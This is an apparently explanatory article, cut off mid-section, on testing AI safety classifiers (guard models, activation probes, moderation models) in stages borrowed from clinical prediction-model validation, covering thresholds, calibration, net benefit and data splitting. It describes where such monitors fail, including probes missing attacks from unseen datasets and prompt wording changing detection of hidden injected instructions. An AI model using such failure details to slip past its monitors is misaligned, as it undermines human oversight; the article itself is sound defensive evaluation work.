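# Testing safety classifiers in stages before they are relied on: lessons from clinical prediction models

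## Safety classifiers and the three-stage test used in medicine

A safety classifier is a model that scores content or conversations with an AI for harm or misuse, so that a system can act on the score. Social platforms run classifiers on posts and images, and AI companies run them on users' questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. A classifier can miss content that may lead to real harm, or raise a false alarm and turn away a nurse with an ordinary question about a drug dose.

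Deciding how much evidence a safety classifier needs before anyone relies on it resembles a problem medicine has worked on for more than thirty years. A clinical prediction model uses a few facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some later event. Methodologists recommend testing these models in a fixed order: development with internal validation, then external validation, then a study of whether using the model improves outcomes. Much of that order applies to safety classifiers, and so does medicine's experience of what happens when people skip steps, which they usually do.

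### From a score to an action

A safety classifier gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into an action. At or above the threshold, the system might block the item, queue it for a human reviewer, or hand the request to a different model. Anthropic hands over requests in this way for biology questions on its Claude Fable 5 model, which it launched in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that flagged requests go to Opus 5, which has less biological skill to offer a malicious user. The item can include more than the user's message. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists memory, files and web search results among the things the classifiers check, so a document that the user never typed can trigger one.

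Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful items but also stops more harmless ones. Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which block many requests that are probably fine so that fewer dangerous ones get through. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions on average triggered any of the model's safeguards. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers against new threats.

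Platform moderation models, one of the three main kinds of safety classifier, screen what people post, and their main constraint is volume. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable language models that take a written policy as input and label content under it, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the models. Running a model like that over a whole platform takes too much time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content its in-house version should assess. OpenAI also found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

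A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model that screens another AI model's inputs or outputs. For its Constitutional Classifiers, a well-documented example, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules about what to allow and forbid, generates artificial training examples from the rules, and trains a language model on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that judges each reply together with the prompt that led to it.

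An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of the language model it monitors, which are long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies the hidden state of each token (a word or part of a word) by a learned list of weights, averages the results over the whole prompt and converts the average into a score. The language model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their employer, Google DeepMind, has since put such probes into its Gemini models.

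Developers also chain classifiers together. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds: a prompt below the lower one passes, a prompt above the upper one counts as an attack, and a large language model classifies the prompts in between. With the large model handling fewer than 10% of prompts, the pair missed fewer attacks than the large model did alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a system in which a probe screens all traffic and a heavier ensemble checks whatever the probe flags, for roughly 1% extra computation. Developers have to test such a chain as a whole, because a harmful exchange that the probe lets through never reaches the second stage.

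### The basic measures, in one example

Suppose an AI service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful, meaning that trained reviewers applying a written policy would label them harmful. Testers score the classifier against the reviewers' judgement, which is called the reference label. Prevalence is the share of items that are harmful in the setting where the classifier runs, which here is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

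The service can choose between two classifiers. Both flag 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Classifier A also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, and classifier B flags 0.05% of them.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 9,999 | 500 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
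| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 15% |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers often call recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Together, these two rates at the chosen threshold are the classifier's operating point. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it determines how many exchanges reviewers open for every harmful one they find. That number is about 112 with classifier A and between six and seven with B. At one minute per exchange, reviewing A's queue takes 168 hours of work a day, and reviewing B's takes just under ten.

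A false-positive rate of 1% sounds respectable. It produces a hopeless queue because harmful exchanges are so rare, and the formula makes the dependence plain:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Classifier A has a positive predictive value (precision) of 98.9% on a test set in which half the items are harmful. With the same threshold, this falls to 0.9% when one item in 10,000 is harmful. Precision measured on a balanced benchmark is therefore almost no guide to precision on live traffic. Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right, is even less useful. At one harmful exchange in 10,000, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99% of exchanges, compared with 99.0% for A and 99.95% for B.

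Classifier B has a rough counterpart in practice. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic without acting on its output, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier generation. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, with no reference labels to show which exchanges were harmful, although Anthropic presents it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. If harmful exchanges are very rare, it is still a reasonable upper bound on the false-positive rate. It provides no evidence about sensitivity, because a system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would produce the same figure.

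Unlike sensitivity and the false-positive rate, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) does not specify a good value in between, because that depends on the context. The example supports this. If A and B returned only "flag" or "no flag", and ties counted as half, their AUROCs would be 0.945 and 0.950, even though the lengths of their review queues differ seventeenfold.

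Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the exchanges to which a well-calibrated classifier assigns a probability of 15%, about 15% turn out to be harmful. If classifier B gave each of its 590 flagged exchanges a probability of 90%, we would expect 531 of them to be harmful, but only 90 are. Calibration can be this poor without affecting the ranking of exchanges, and therefore the AUROC. Poor calibration is also easy to produce. A classifier trained on a dataset in which half the exchanges are harmful will tend to overestimate the probability of harm where harmful exchanges are less common. A classifier that starts out well calibrated may also become less so over time, which is called calibration drift.

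### What each clinical stage is for

Most clinical prediction models are tiny compared with a guard model, but size makes little difference to the logic of testing. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rule that predicts nausea after surgery using only the patient's sex, smoking status, history of nausea or motion sickness, and use of opioids after the operation.

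During development, researchers choose the predictors, fit the model and do internal validation, testing the model on data from the same source as the development data. They want to know whether it has learned patterns that hold across the population or only quirks of the sample. Collins and colleagues warn that performance often looks excellent on the development data and much worse on separate data, even when the new patients come from the same population.

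External validation tests the fixed model on data from a different time, place, population or source to see whether it still performs well. Often it does not, as hospitals found with the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In an impact study, researchers compare what happens when clinicians use the model with what happens when they do not. A high AUROC cannot establish that a model is useful in practice, because an accurate prediction helps nobody if clinicians ignore it or would have made the same decision without it. Cowley and colleagues give the Ottawa Ankle Rule as an example of success. Emergency doctors had been ordering many X-rays of ankles that most of them already thought were unbroken, and studies found that the rule reduced both X-rays and costs.

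Cowley and colleagues also set out what each level of evidence permits, following an earlier scheme by Reilly and Evans. A model that has been developed but not validated should not be used in clinical practice, with a possible exception for one built for a single setting. After successful external validation in one similar setting, clinicians may use it cautiously on similar patients. After validation in varied settings, they may trust its predictions. Only an impact study that shows better care justifies using the model as a decision rule, which directs treatment instead of informing the person who decides. A safety classifier that blocks requests without human review directs decisions as soon as it is deployed, so by the clinical scheme it needs this highest level of evidence.

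"Validation" means different things in machine learning and medicine. In machine learning, a validation set is usually a portion of data that developers use to make choices about the model. Kramár and colleagues select each classifier's threshold on a validation set and report errors on separate test data. In clinical terms, picking the threshold is part of development, so a machine-learning team that has "validated" its classifier may only have tuned it. The test sets Kramár and colleagues use, which deliberately differ from the training data, come closer to the clinical meaning. Even within medicine, Collins and colleagues consider it misleading to call a model "validated" because someone has run a validation study, since the study may have been small or its results poor.

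### Medical practice, and where classifiers differ

Medical researchers rarely follow the full three-stage sequence. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 109 articles published between 1995 and 2020, each of which used regression to develop a clinical prediction model. They then searched 5,821 later publications citing those articles for further testing. Eighteen of the 109 models (17%) were externally validated after development, only ten of them by researchers who had no part in the original work. The share rises to 23% when articles that included their own external validation are counted. Only one of the 109 models had its impact assessed, in two studies that lacked a strong comparison group. First-stage testing was also often missing from the articles, with only 27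 reporting internal validation and 31 giving any information on calibration.

Clinicians used some of the models without thorough testing. Arshi and colleagues surveyed the developers and received replies for 34 of the 109 articles. For 17 of those, developers reported that clinicians had used the model in practice, at a median of five sites. Four of the 17 models had been externally validated after development, and none had a published impact assessment. The share in use is probably an overestimate, because developers whose models were adopted had more reason to reply. Citation searches also miss studies, and a hospital may check a model without publishing the result. The sample excludes machine-learning models. These limitations do not change the basic finding that adoption did not track the evidence.

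In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) trace the idea of testing prediction models in phases, as drugs are tested, back to 1993. They observe that quality control is still far looser for prediction models than for drugs. Their example is PHREND, certified software that helps choose the next therapy for a patient with multiple sclerosis. As far as they know, it has had only limited external validation, and nobody has yet shown that its choices lead to better results for patients. This is partly because the trial required would be large and slow. They calculate that detecting an improvement in treatment success from 65% to 70% would require 1,380 patients in each group and could take four years.

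Some of this is harder for safety classifiers than for clinical models. People try to evade classifiers, whereas patients seldom try to defeat a risk score. What counts as harmful also depends on policy. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four written categories, from prohibited to benign, and says that it may revise them, which would make some existing reference labels wrong. Harmful items are also far rarer than most clinical outcomes. In Arshi and colleagues' sample, the median study had 305 patients, and the median number with the outcome was 76. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to label about 760,000 randomly sampled exchanges to find 76 harmful ones. Versions also change within weeks. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, was back from a suspension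 by 1 July with a new classifier. On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it, cutting biology hand-overs by about 85% in its own tests. By 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Evaluation methods change too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions against comparing its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. A four-year trial of the kind PHREND needs would end long after the developer had replaced the classifier being tested.

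## Before testing: stating the use, the harm and the pass marks

A team should write down its requirements for a classifier before it runs any test, because a team that picks its pass marks after seeing the results will be tempted to pick ones the classifier has already met. The document has to state who and what the classifier will screen, what happens when it flags something, which policy defines harm, and which results count as a pass. Each later stage of testing can then serve as a gate, a point at which the classifier must meet the written requirements before anyone uses it more widely. The requirements can stay the same each time the developer replaces the classifier.

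### Who is screened, and what a flag does

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that a model should not be called "valid" in general, only valid for the populations and settings in which it has been tested. They use "targeted validation" to mean testing a model where people intend to use it. Their example is T-MACS, which predicts heart attacks in patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city, which is good evidence for using it in Manchester. A London hospital would need a new test, because its patients may be more or less sick and the predictors may work differently for them. A later study in Australia and New Zealand provides little evidence for using the model in either city.

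The principle can also save work. Sperrin and colleagues think thorough internal validation may be enough if the development data already represent the intended setting and the sample is large. Few safety classifiers are likely to meet both conditions. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples, which are not a sample of real traffic.

Teams that cannot test in the intended setting have what Sperrin and colleagues call a validation gap, and should describe how the test setting differs from the intended one. Judging whether the two are similar enough is hard. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (Ning, Volovici and colleagues, 2023) discusses a German score that predicts whether a patient's circulation will return after a cardiac arrest. Circulation returned in 43.8% of the German cases, but the score did not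 transfer best to places with a similar rate. It was poorly calibrated for some groups of patients in two European studies with rates of 44% and 50%, and well calibrated in one with a rate of 28%.

The statement of use for a safety classifier should cover the product, the languages, the kinds of user, whether the classifier sees single messages or whole conversations, and what happens when it flags something. "Detecting harmful content" is too vague to test. A testable statement would be "Screening English-language chats on a consumer assistant and sending flagged ones to a reviewer." The action matters because a mistaken flag wastes a minute of a reviewer's time in one system and closes a user's account in another. If the company later moves the classifier to a coding product, or lets it block without review, that is a new use and needs either a new test or a reasoned argument that the earlier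 tests still apply.

### What counts as harm

A team usually produces reference labels by having at least two reviewers judge each exchange in a sample and a senior reviewer settle disagreements. Every later measurement depends on these labels.

When harm is rare, even careful reviewers can make a classifier's measured sensitivity badly wrong. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful exchanges in a million, reviewers recognise all 100 but also mislabel one in every 1,000 harmless exchanges. They will label about 1,100 exchanges as harmful, and about 1,000 of those labels will be wrong. Classifier B, which catches 90 of the real 100, would then appear to have a sensitivity of about 8%, provided its errors are unrelated to the reviewers'. If it tends to misjudge the same exchanges as they do, its measured sensitivity will be higher, but only because the shared mistakes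 are counted as correct detections. Rechecking everything labelled harmful takes little work compared with the first review.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their labels are right. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that several measures can agree because they share the same bias. They mention toxicity labels, which earlier research found to be affected by dialect. If reviewers all misread a dialect as abusive, they will agree and still be wrong. Mukundan and colleagues contrast this with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease with a clinical definition and visible signs in a photograph of the retina, which give the label a basis outside the graders' opinions. Similarly, the label "code that encrypts a victim's files" depends less on reviewers' opinions than "harassment" does.

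When the policy changes, somebody has to relabel the test set, even for a classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard that needs no retraining. The team should record the policy version with every label so it knows which labels to revisit.

The hardest failure to notice is a label that measures something other than the harm. The best-known clinical case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for almost 50,000 patients of a large academic hospital. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict health care costs, which insurance claims record in detail.

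The score worked as a predictor of cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care and lower trust in the health system as likely reasons. They estimated that closing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

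More thorough testing of how well the algorithm predicted cost would not have exposed its bias against Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different label, and all three predicted reasonably well. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

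Safety teams also have convenient but flawed labels. User reports depend on who bothers to complain, and records of past removals leave out whatever moderators never saw. Labels in public datasets can be flawed too. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tests phishing classifiers on public email archives and, following earlier work, counts ordinary spam as phishing. Spam makes up 71.3% of the positive examples, so a classifier could miss every real phishing email and still show a sensitivity of 71%. The paper also reports that a simple text model could tell which archive an email came from 97.7% of the time, so a classifier might do well partly by recognising the archive.

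Before building anything, a team can check for a bad label by labelling a small sample in two ways and comparing the results. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes the use of this method in the health-care case with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

### From the costs of error to a threshold

Once the use and the harm are on paper, the team can work out how sure the classifier should be before the system acts. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) starts from the value of each of the four possible outcomes: *a* for a true positive, *b* for a false positive, *c* for a false negative and *d* for a true negative. Acting on a harmful item gains *a* − *c*. Acting on a harmless one loses *d* − *b*. If an item has probability *q* of being harmful, acting is worthwhile when

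q × (a − c) > (1 − q) × (d − b)

Call the break-even probability p. Setting the two sides equal gives

p / (1 − p) = (d − b) / (a − c)

The left-hand side is the odds at p, which equals the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. With p at 10%, the odds are one to nine, so the team will accept up to nine false positives for each harmful item it catches. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a surgical example. A model called ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and doctors often use 10% as the threshold for choosing advanced surgery over a conservative operation. That means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

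Net benefit uses the same exchange rate to put both kinds of result on one scale. With TP true positives and FP false positives among N items,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to the profit of an importer who pays in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and p sets the exchange rate. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a classifier with a negative net benefit is worse than no classifier.

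Suppose the service in the example sets p at 1%, which makes catching one harmful exchange worth 99 false positives. Per million exchanges, classifier A scores 90 − 9,999/99, or about −11, and classifier B scores 90 − 500/99, or about +85, out of a possible 100. The service would do better to switch A off, but that depends on p, as the table shows.

| Value of p | False positives worth one catch | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flag everything |
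|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | +80 | +89 | −901 |
| 1% | 99 | −11 | +85 | −10,000 |
| 10% | 9 | −1,021 | +34 | −111,000 |
| 20% | 4 | −2,410 | −35 | −249,875 |

(Net benefit per million exchanges, in harmful exchanges caught.)

Plotting these figures against p gives a decision curve. Each classifier's curve crosses zero where p equals its positive predictive value (the share of its flags that are right), which is 0.9% for A and 15% for B. A classifier is therefore better than flagging nothing only if its positive predictive value is higher than p.

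AUROC is almost the same for A and B, and it cannot settle the choice between them because it accounts for neither the harm done by each kind of error nor the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, although doctors following the model would then advise even women at very high risk against advanced surgery. Machine-learning researchers rarely use measures that take the harms of errors into account. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy, which treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, was the most common measure at two of the conferences and AUROC at the third.

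Some common pass marks have a similar weakness. A and B would both pass a requirement of at least 90% sensitivity. Another practice is to choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of harmless items not flagged) minus one. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses this method to set what it calls the optimal threshold for its guardrail classifiers. Van Calster and colleagues object that the method implicitly sets p equal to the prevalence, which in the example would mean accepting 9,999 false positives for each harmful exchange caught. Someone might defend that ratio for certain harms, but they should choose it deliberately.

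The choice between real guard models can depend on the same arithmetic. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares several on identical items. On average across its benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of harmful items and flagged 4.8% of harmless ones, while WildGuard 7B missed 10.9% and flagged 13.1%. If half the traffic were harmful, WildGuard would be the better choice for any p below 74%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, WildGuard would raise about 3,500 extra false alarms for each extra harmful exchange it caught, and it would be the better choice only for p below 0.03%.

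### Review and blocking need different thresholds

The value of p depends as much on the action as on the harm. Sending an exchange to a reviewer takes some staff time and reduces the user's privacy. Blocking it turns the user away, and suspending an account can make them lose their work. At a p of 1%, classifier B is good for selecting exchanges to review. If the service decided that automatic blocking needed a p of 20%, B's net benefit would be negative, because about 85% of the exchanges it blocked would be harmless.

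The threshold also depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If it cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and the two events are equally bad, only patients with a risk of at least 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. If half the people a classifier blocks find what they wanted elsewhere, blocking achieves half as much, and p should roughly double if it is small.

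Bista and colleagues set separate cut-offs for clearing an email, sending it to an analyst, escalating it to a specialist and blocking it reversibly. As long as new email resembles the calibration sample, at most 10% of legitimate emails go to an analyst or face stricter action, and at most 0.5% are blocked. These limits apply to the false-positive rate and do not set p. In the chat example, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would mean blocking about 5,000 harmless exchanges to stop at most 100 harmful ones, which makes sense only if p is below 2%.

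Applying p directly to a classifier's score works only if the score is a well-calibrated probability, and many are not. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest guard models at telling safe from unsafe text but give less reliable probabilities. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, for the probability that each email was phishing, it used only 11 different values. None lay between 0 and 5%, so thresholds of 1% and 4% would flag the same emails. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that reasons before answering put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were held to 1%. A team may find that its classifier cannot operate at the p it has chosen, so it is better to check this before deployment.

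### When nobody can agree on the cost

Setting p for a classifier that screens for help with biological attacks means judging how many harmless exchanges are worth stopping to catch one harmful one. Nobody knows the right number, but any threshold implies a limit on it. Suppose the company running the service could lower B's threshold and catch one more harmful exchange per million by stopping 2,000 more harmless ones. If it declines, it has valued that catch at less than 2,000 interruptions. Blocking every exchange would catch the ten harmful ones that B misses, but it would stop almost 100,000 harmless exchanges for each. A company that keeps the service running behind B has decided that this is too many.

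This reply shows that a ratio is always in use, but not that the ratio is right or that the people exposed to the risk would accept it. Medicine has a similar problem. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the gains and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure, so doctors work with ranges instead. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 false positives per true positive.

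A range of values for p is often enough. Classifier B beats A at every value of p, because it catches as many harmful exchanges with fewer false alarms, so people who disagree about p can still agree on which to use and would disagree only about whether B is good enough. But a team does need to give some value or range. As Vickers and colleagues put it, if nobody can say whether a predicted risk of 40% is high or low, the model cannot be used to make a decision.

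The objection applies more strongly to another feature of net benefit, that it counts all harmful exchanges equally. Ninety caught attempts at petty fraud would outweigh ten missed requests for help with a pathogen. The remedy is to give each category of harm its own p and pass marks, so that good results on common, minor harms cannot hide bad ones on rare, severe harms.

### An existing template

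The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* starts with the requirements and includes a template of questions for developers to answer.

First, the developer states its requirements. It takes a rule from its usage policy, such as one against using the model for malicious cyberattacks, and turns it into a claim that the safeguards must prevent that use. AISI also recommends naming the kinds of attacker the developer has in mind and any assumptions it makes. Second, the developer lists its safeguards. Some, including classifiers, stop people who have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Others keep attackers out altogether or keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third, the developer gathers evidence,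 for example from tests on existing datasets or from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. AISI wants third parties either to collect this evidence or to assess it. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the original claim, and ideally shares its reasoning with outsiders and publishes a version, redacted if necessary.

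AISI's steps are in the right order, but a classifier team would need to add to the first one. "Must prevent" is not a pass mark, since even a classifier that catches 90% of harmful exchanges does not strictly prevent them. AISI's summary of the steps also sets no limit on harm to ordinary users, so a system that blocked everyone could meet the requirement. Where no cost ratio is available, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests starting instead from a level of risk that the developer specifies in advance.

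A fuller requirement for the example service might read as follows. The classifier screens English-language chats on the consumer assistant for requests for help with cyberattacks, as defined in version 3 of the policy. A flag sends the exchange to a reviewer, and p is 1%. The classifier passes if its net benefit is above zero and above that of the system it would replace, measured on a labelled sample of the service's own traffic not used in training. On the example's figures, A fails, and B passes if it also beats the existing system. If the company changed "sends the exchange to a reviewer" to "blocks the exchange" and raised p to 20%, both would fail.

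## First gate: development and internal validation

After writing down the requirements, the team builds the classifier and tests it on data from the same sources it used to build it. This internal validation is the easiest way to find out that a classifier does not work. But it can make a bad classifier look excellent if the test examples are too similar to those used to build it, so the team must first decide how to divide its data.

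### Dividing the data

The first step is to remove near-duplicates. People copy the same harmful prompts from one public collection to another, and a language model asked for training examples may produce hundreds of variations on one sentence. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, the classifier can classify the second correctly by memorizing the first.

For *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) combined nine public sources of jailbreak prompts, which try to get an AI model to break its safety rules. They cleaned and deduplicated the data, reducing it from 56,271 examples to 43,523. They then compared a digital fingerprint of each text to confirm that none appeared in both the training and test data. But changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so this check finds only exact copies. Finding near-duplicates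 requires a measure of similarity, such as the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common.

The second step is to split the data by source, author, template and date instead of at random. A random split puts examples from every source in both the training and test sets, so the test can't show how the classifier handles a source it has not seen. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two approaches using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests. Activation probes on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Given 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, the probes would rate the harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious in about four pairs by the first test and 88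 by the second.

Some of that fall may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, which may not be on the same scale. Accuracy also fell within individual datasets, but by very different amounts. It dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other language models and found AUROC gaps of 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

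Splitting by author keeps all of one prolific abuser's posts together in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by template does the same for artificial examples generated from one instruction, and all messages from a conversation should also stay together. In a split by date, the team trains on older examples and tests on newer ones. Collins and colleagues advise against this for clinical models because it leaves the most recent patients out of development. Safety classifiers have the same drawback, but misuse changes quickly, and testing on newer examples is the closest the team can get to testing on next month's traffic using the development data.

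Collins and colleagues prefer to hold out each hospital or region in turn and then build the final model on all the data. A model for predicting deterioration in COVID-19 patients was developed this way with 74,944 people in nine UK regions, and its AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. Fomin's probes were much less consistent. With the default threshold, they caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset and 42.8% in another. A team that sees a spread like this should report the worst results along with the average.

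### Setting the threshold and freezing the system

The team now needs three separate sets of examples: one to train the classifier, one to choose its threshold and one for the final test. If the team chose the threshold on the final test data, it would favour whichever value happened to suit those examples. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, so a threshold tuned on one dataset may be badly wrong for another.

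Before the final test, the team freezes the model, prompt, threshold and parsing code together. When a language model is the classifier, the prompt matters as much as the model. Fomin gave the same Llama model four differently worded instructions for spotting attacks hidden in emails and other documents. Depending on the wording, it caught between 11% and 93% of them, with false-positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. A fifth prompt asked the model to reason first. When the input contained an attack, its answers were cut off before they reached a verdict, so the parsing code had no verdict to read. The test should count whether the system then blocks or allows the exchange, because that is part of the classifier's behaviour.

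In *Safety-Flag*, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" switched a model's main error between false alarms and missed harmful content in four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For testing purposes, even a small later edit to the prompt therefore creates a new classifier.

### Optimism and the bootstrap

Optimism is the gap between a model's performance on the data used to fit it and its usually worse performance on new data from the same population. Collins and colleagues demonstrate optimism with a model that predicts death within 28 days of an injury. They used data on 20,207 patients and 14 predictors, ten of which were random noise. The model's AUROC was 0.815 on the full dataset. When they fitted the model to small samples and measured it on those same samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to almost 1.

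The bootstrap estimates optimism without setting any data aside. Suppose a team trains an activation probe on 400 labelled exchanges and measures an AUROC of 0.90 on the same 400. It then works through these steps:

1. Draw 400 exchanges at random from the original 400, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Train a new probe on this sample, repeating every choice made the first time, such as which layer of the language model to read.
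3. Measure the new probe on its own sample and again on the original 400.
4. Subtract the second result from the first to get one estimate of optimism.
5. Repeat the process many times and subtract the average optimism from 0.90.

Three rounds might look like this:

| Round | AUROC on its own sample | AUROC on the original 400 | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
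| 3 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

The average optimism is 0.05, so the corrected AUROC is 0.85. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 rounds. If the data contain groups, such as many prompts by one author, the team should draw whole groups instead of single exchanges.

Retraining 500 times is practical for a probe, which may take minutes to train, but not for a large guard model. For such models, Collins and colleagues accept a single split into development and test data, provided that both parts are very large and the team splits only once. Repeated splitting lets a team keep trying until it gets a result it likes. If a classifier's true sensitivity were 85% and the team tried it on ten independent test sets of 100 harmful exchanges each, the best result would average about 90%, high enough to pass a 90% requirement that the classifier does not meet. A team that rebuilds its classifier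 after failing the final test also needs fresh test data, because it has now used the old set for development.

The bootstrap corrects only for chance features of a sample, because every round draws on the same sources. Cross-validation also guards against optimism, by testing each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts. Fomin measured an AUROC of 0.996 this way, but that result did not show how much worse the probes would do on an unfamiliar dataset.

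### Measuring calibration

The simplest check of calibration compares the number of harmful items observed with the number predicted, which is the sum of all the predicted probabilities. A ratio of one means that the average predicted probability matches the proportion of items that are harmful. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women and found a ratio of 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model had predicted.

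The calibration slope measures whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate. To calculate it, analysts convert each predicted probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fit a logistic regression that predicts the true outcome from them. The slope is the coefficient on the log-odds and is ideally one. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, the outcome occurs in 75% of cases given a prediction of 90%, and in 25% of cases given a prediction of 10%. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right even though they were too low on average.

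A calibration plot gives more detail. It puts predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical one, so a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. Analysts sort the predictions into groups, often ten, and calculate

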